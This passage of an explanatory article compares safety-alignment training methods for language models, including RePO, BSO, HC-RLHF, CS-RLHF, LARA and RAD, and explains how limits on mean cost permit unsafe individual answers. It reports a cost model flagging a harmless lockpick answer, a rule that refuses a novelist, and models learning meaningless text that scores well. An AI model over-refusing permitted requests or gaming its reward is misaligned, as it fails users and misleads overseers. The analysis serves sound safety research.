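Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The first three columns of numbers in the table come from learned reward and cost models. For the last column, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged responses to a different set of prompts, most of them written to test safety.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe responses | Safe according to GPT-4o |
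|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
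| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF clearly shows safety compensation. Its mean cost is almost 7 units below the limit, yet 23% of its responses are unsafe. RePO reduces the unsafe share to 8.5%, a large improvement but still far from meeting the limit on every prompt.

Peng and colleagues scored the RePO models with the same cost model that trained them, which weakens the comparison. On Llama, they also used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF, so the positive part may not explain the whole difference. But RePO was also safer in their training curves for Alpaca-7B, averaged over five runs. It ended with only a few unsafe responses out of 128, while Safe RLHF ended with about a third of each batch unsafe.

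Newer methods pursue the same strict limit without reinforcement learning. SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward or cost model. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive a family of such methods that includes SafeDPO. They subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response, which enforces the strict limit only as the penalty goes to infinity. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two so that the model learns to prefer the safe one. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair, so the model never trains on a prompt that has only unsafe responses in the data, and its safety on that prompt depends on what it learns from others.

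On Llama3.2-3B and a smaller Qwen model, BSO balanced helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO. On the Qwen model, a penalty of 30 worked best and results got worse from 40 upwards, so in practice the method stays well short of the strict limit. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test RePO, so it is unclear whether their method is safer than RePO or mainly simpler. The RePO and BSO experiments also used models with at most seven billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

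### Firmer limits on the mean

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on the mean but adds a Seldonian test on held-out prompts to make it more reliable. Its method, HC-RLHF, first trains a model under a tighter limit, which requires the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the ceiling. If the sample mean is normally distributed, the probability that the test then returns a model whose true mean cost is over the ceiling is at most δ.

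With δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. Assuming the trials are independent, this is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. In a separate comparison with one run per ceiling, HC-RLHF met all five ceilings from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

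None of this prevents safety compensation. With 100 test prompts split at random between medicines and cars, the chatbot in the example would pass the test about 98% of the time at δ = 0.1. With more data, it would be even more likely to pass, because its true mean cost is below zero.

CS-RLHF, which Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, introduced, looks more like RePO because it also penalises a positive part. But it takes the positive part *after* averaging:

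maximise E[R] − λ max(0, E[C] − d)

For the two answers about medicines and cars, RePO would penalise a mean of 2.5, while this formula gives max(0, −2.5) = 0 and so no penalty. Pandit and colleagues say they enforce safety in expectation, not for each response, because they expect that limiting the worst response would make training brittle.

Their λ is fixed, which avoids the swings of a learned multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a weight λ of at least R_max ÷ ε keeps the mean cost within ε of the limit, because no gain in reward could offset the penalty for a larger excess. Their theorem gives the same weight for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but that range requires a weight twice as large.

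On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to the CS-RLHF cost model. The gap was smaller when people compared responses to 1,172 prompts. They found CS-RLHF less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF less harmful on 455. The two methods also use different cost models, so these results don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

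LARA, described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model unchanged and applies the multiplier λ when the model answers. It samples several responses to each of a small set of prompts and uses their rewards (R) and costs (C) to search for the λ at which the mean cost just meets the limit. For each new prompt, the system can then generate N responses and send the one with the highest R − λC. In tests, the mean cost stayed within the limit at the calibrated λ but exceeded it at lower values. LARA performed best among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety.

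LARA's guarantee again applies to the mean. On Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated λ was 0.6, so a response with a cost of 5 would be chosen over a refusal with a cost of −5 if its reward were more than 6 units higher. The cost model scores every candidate before the user sees any, so a designer could discard all candidates with a positive cost and refuse to answer if none remained. This shield would enforce a limit on each response, to the extent that the cost model is accurate.

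### A limit on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method whose constraint compares the whole distribution of the trained model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. The goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that for every cost level t, the trained model's cost exceeds t no more often than the reference model's does. Equivalently, if one sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position.

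RAD pools the costs of all prompts before sorting them, so it guarantees nothing about any single prompt. Suppose the reference model's costs are −10 for medicines and 5 for cars, and the trained model's are 4 for medicines and −11 for cars. The sorted costs improve from −10 and 5 to −11 and 4, so the trained model dominates even though its advice on medicines has become harmful.

The constraint used in training is also weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements at all positions, without subtracting any deterioration, and requires the total to reach a threshold (10 in the experiments). If the costs changed from −10 and 5 to −40 and 8, the improvement would average 15 and pass, even though the worst response would be more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues note that the constraint alone doesn't certify dominance, but they say that deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges.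 RAD can also give the highest costs more weight, which makes it harder to pass by improving low-cost responses while the worst ones deteriorate.

They trained seven versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different weighting of the costs. The cost model rated 88% to 97% of responses as safe, depending on the version, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before safety training. Five versions did better than Safe RLHF and two did worse. The best version put all the weight on the highest costs. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, five of the seven won more comparisons against Safe RLHF than they lost, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, though some margins were small compared with the variation between training runs.

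### The cost is also a guess

All of these guarantees apply to the output of a cost model, which can be wrong. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says that picking a lock isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords.

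Their own cost model, which learns only from safe and unsafe labels, did better. It accepted 786 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, though human experts judged 72 of those unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 of the 1,000. That low rate is hard to reconcile with the RePO experiments, where a published Safe RLHF cost model accepted 91% of a Safe RLHF model's responses. The two papers used different prompts and may also have used the scores differently.

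HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA train their cost models only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the cost of every response to one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the data don't set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful, or put different prompts on the same scale. Safe RLHF adds labels to set the boundary. Pandit and colleagues object that comparisons can outweigh the labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels.

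Training can also reinforce harmful responses to which the cost model wrongly assigns a low cost. Peng and colleagues scale the reward and cost terms partly to stop the language model from producing meaningless text that scores well.

### New prompts and hidden purposes

The prompts in use may also differ from those in training. In the example, the chatbot breaks its limit on the mean once more than two-thirds of the questions are about cars. A limit on each response would still hold if the same prompts came in different proportions, but not if new wordings led to harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same, and warn that LARA's multiplier may be wrong if the calibration prompts are unrepresentative. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that new jailbreak prompts may defeat CS-RLHF.

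Even when a prompt is familiar, the system can't observe why someone is asking. A novelist and a burglar who send the same question about locks will get the same answer, or answers drawn with the same probabilities, as happens with treatments for patients with identical records. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it could help anyone do harm, whatever the user's stated purpose, and leave responses that depend on intent to future work. This rule protects the burglar's victims, but it also denies the novelist answers that a burglar could misuse.
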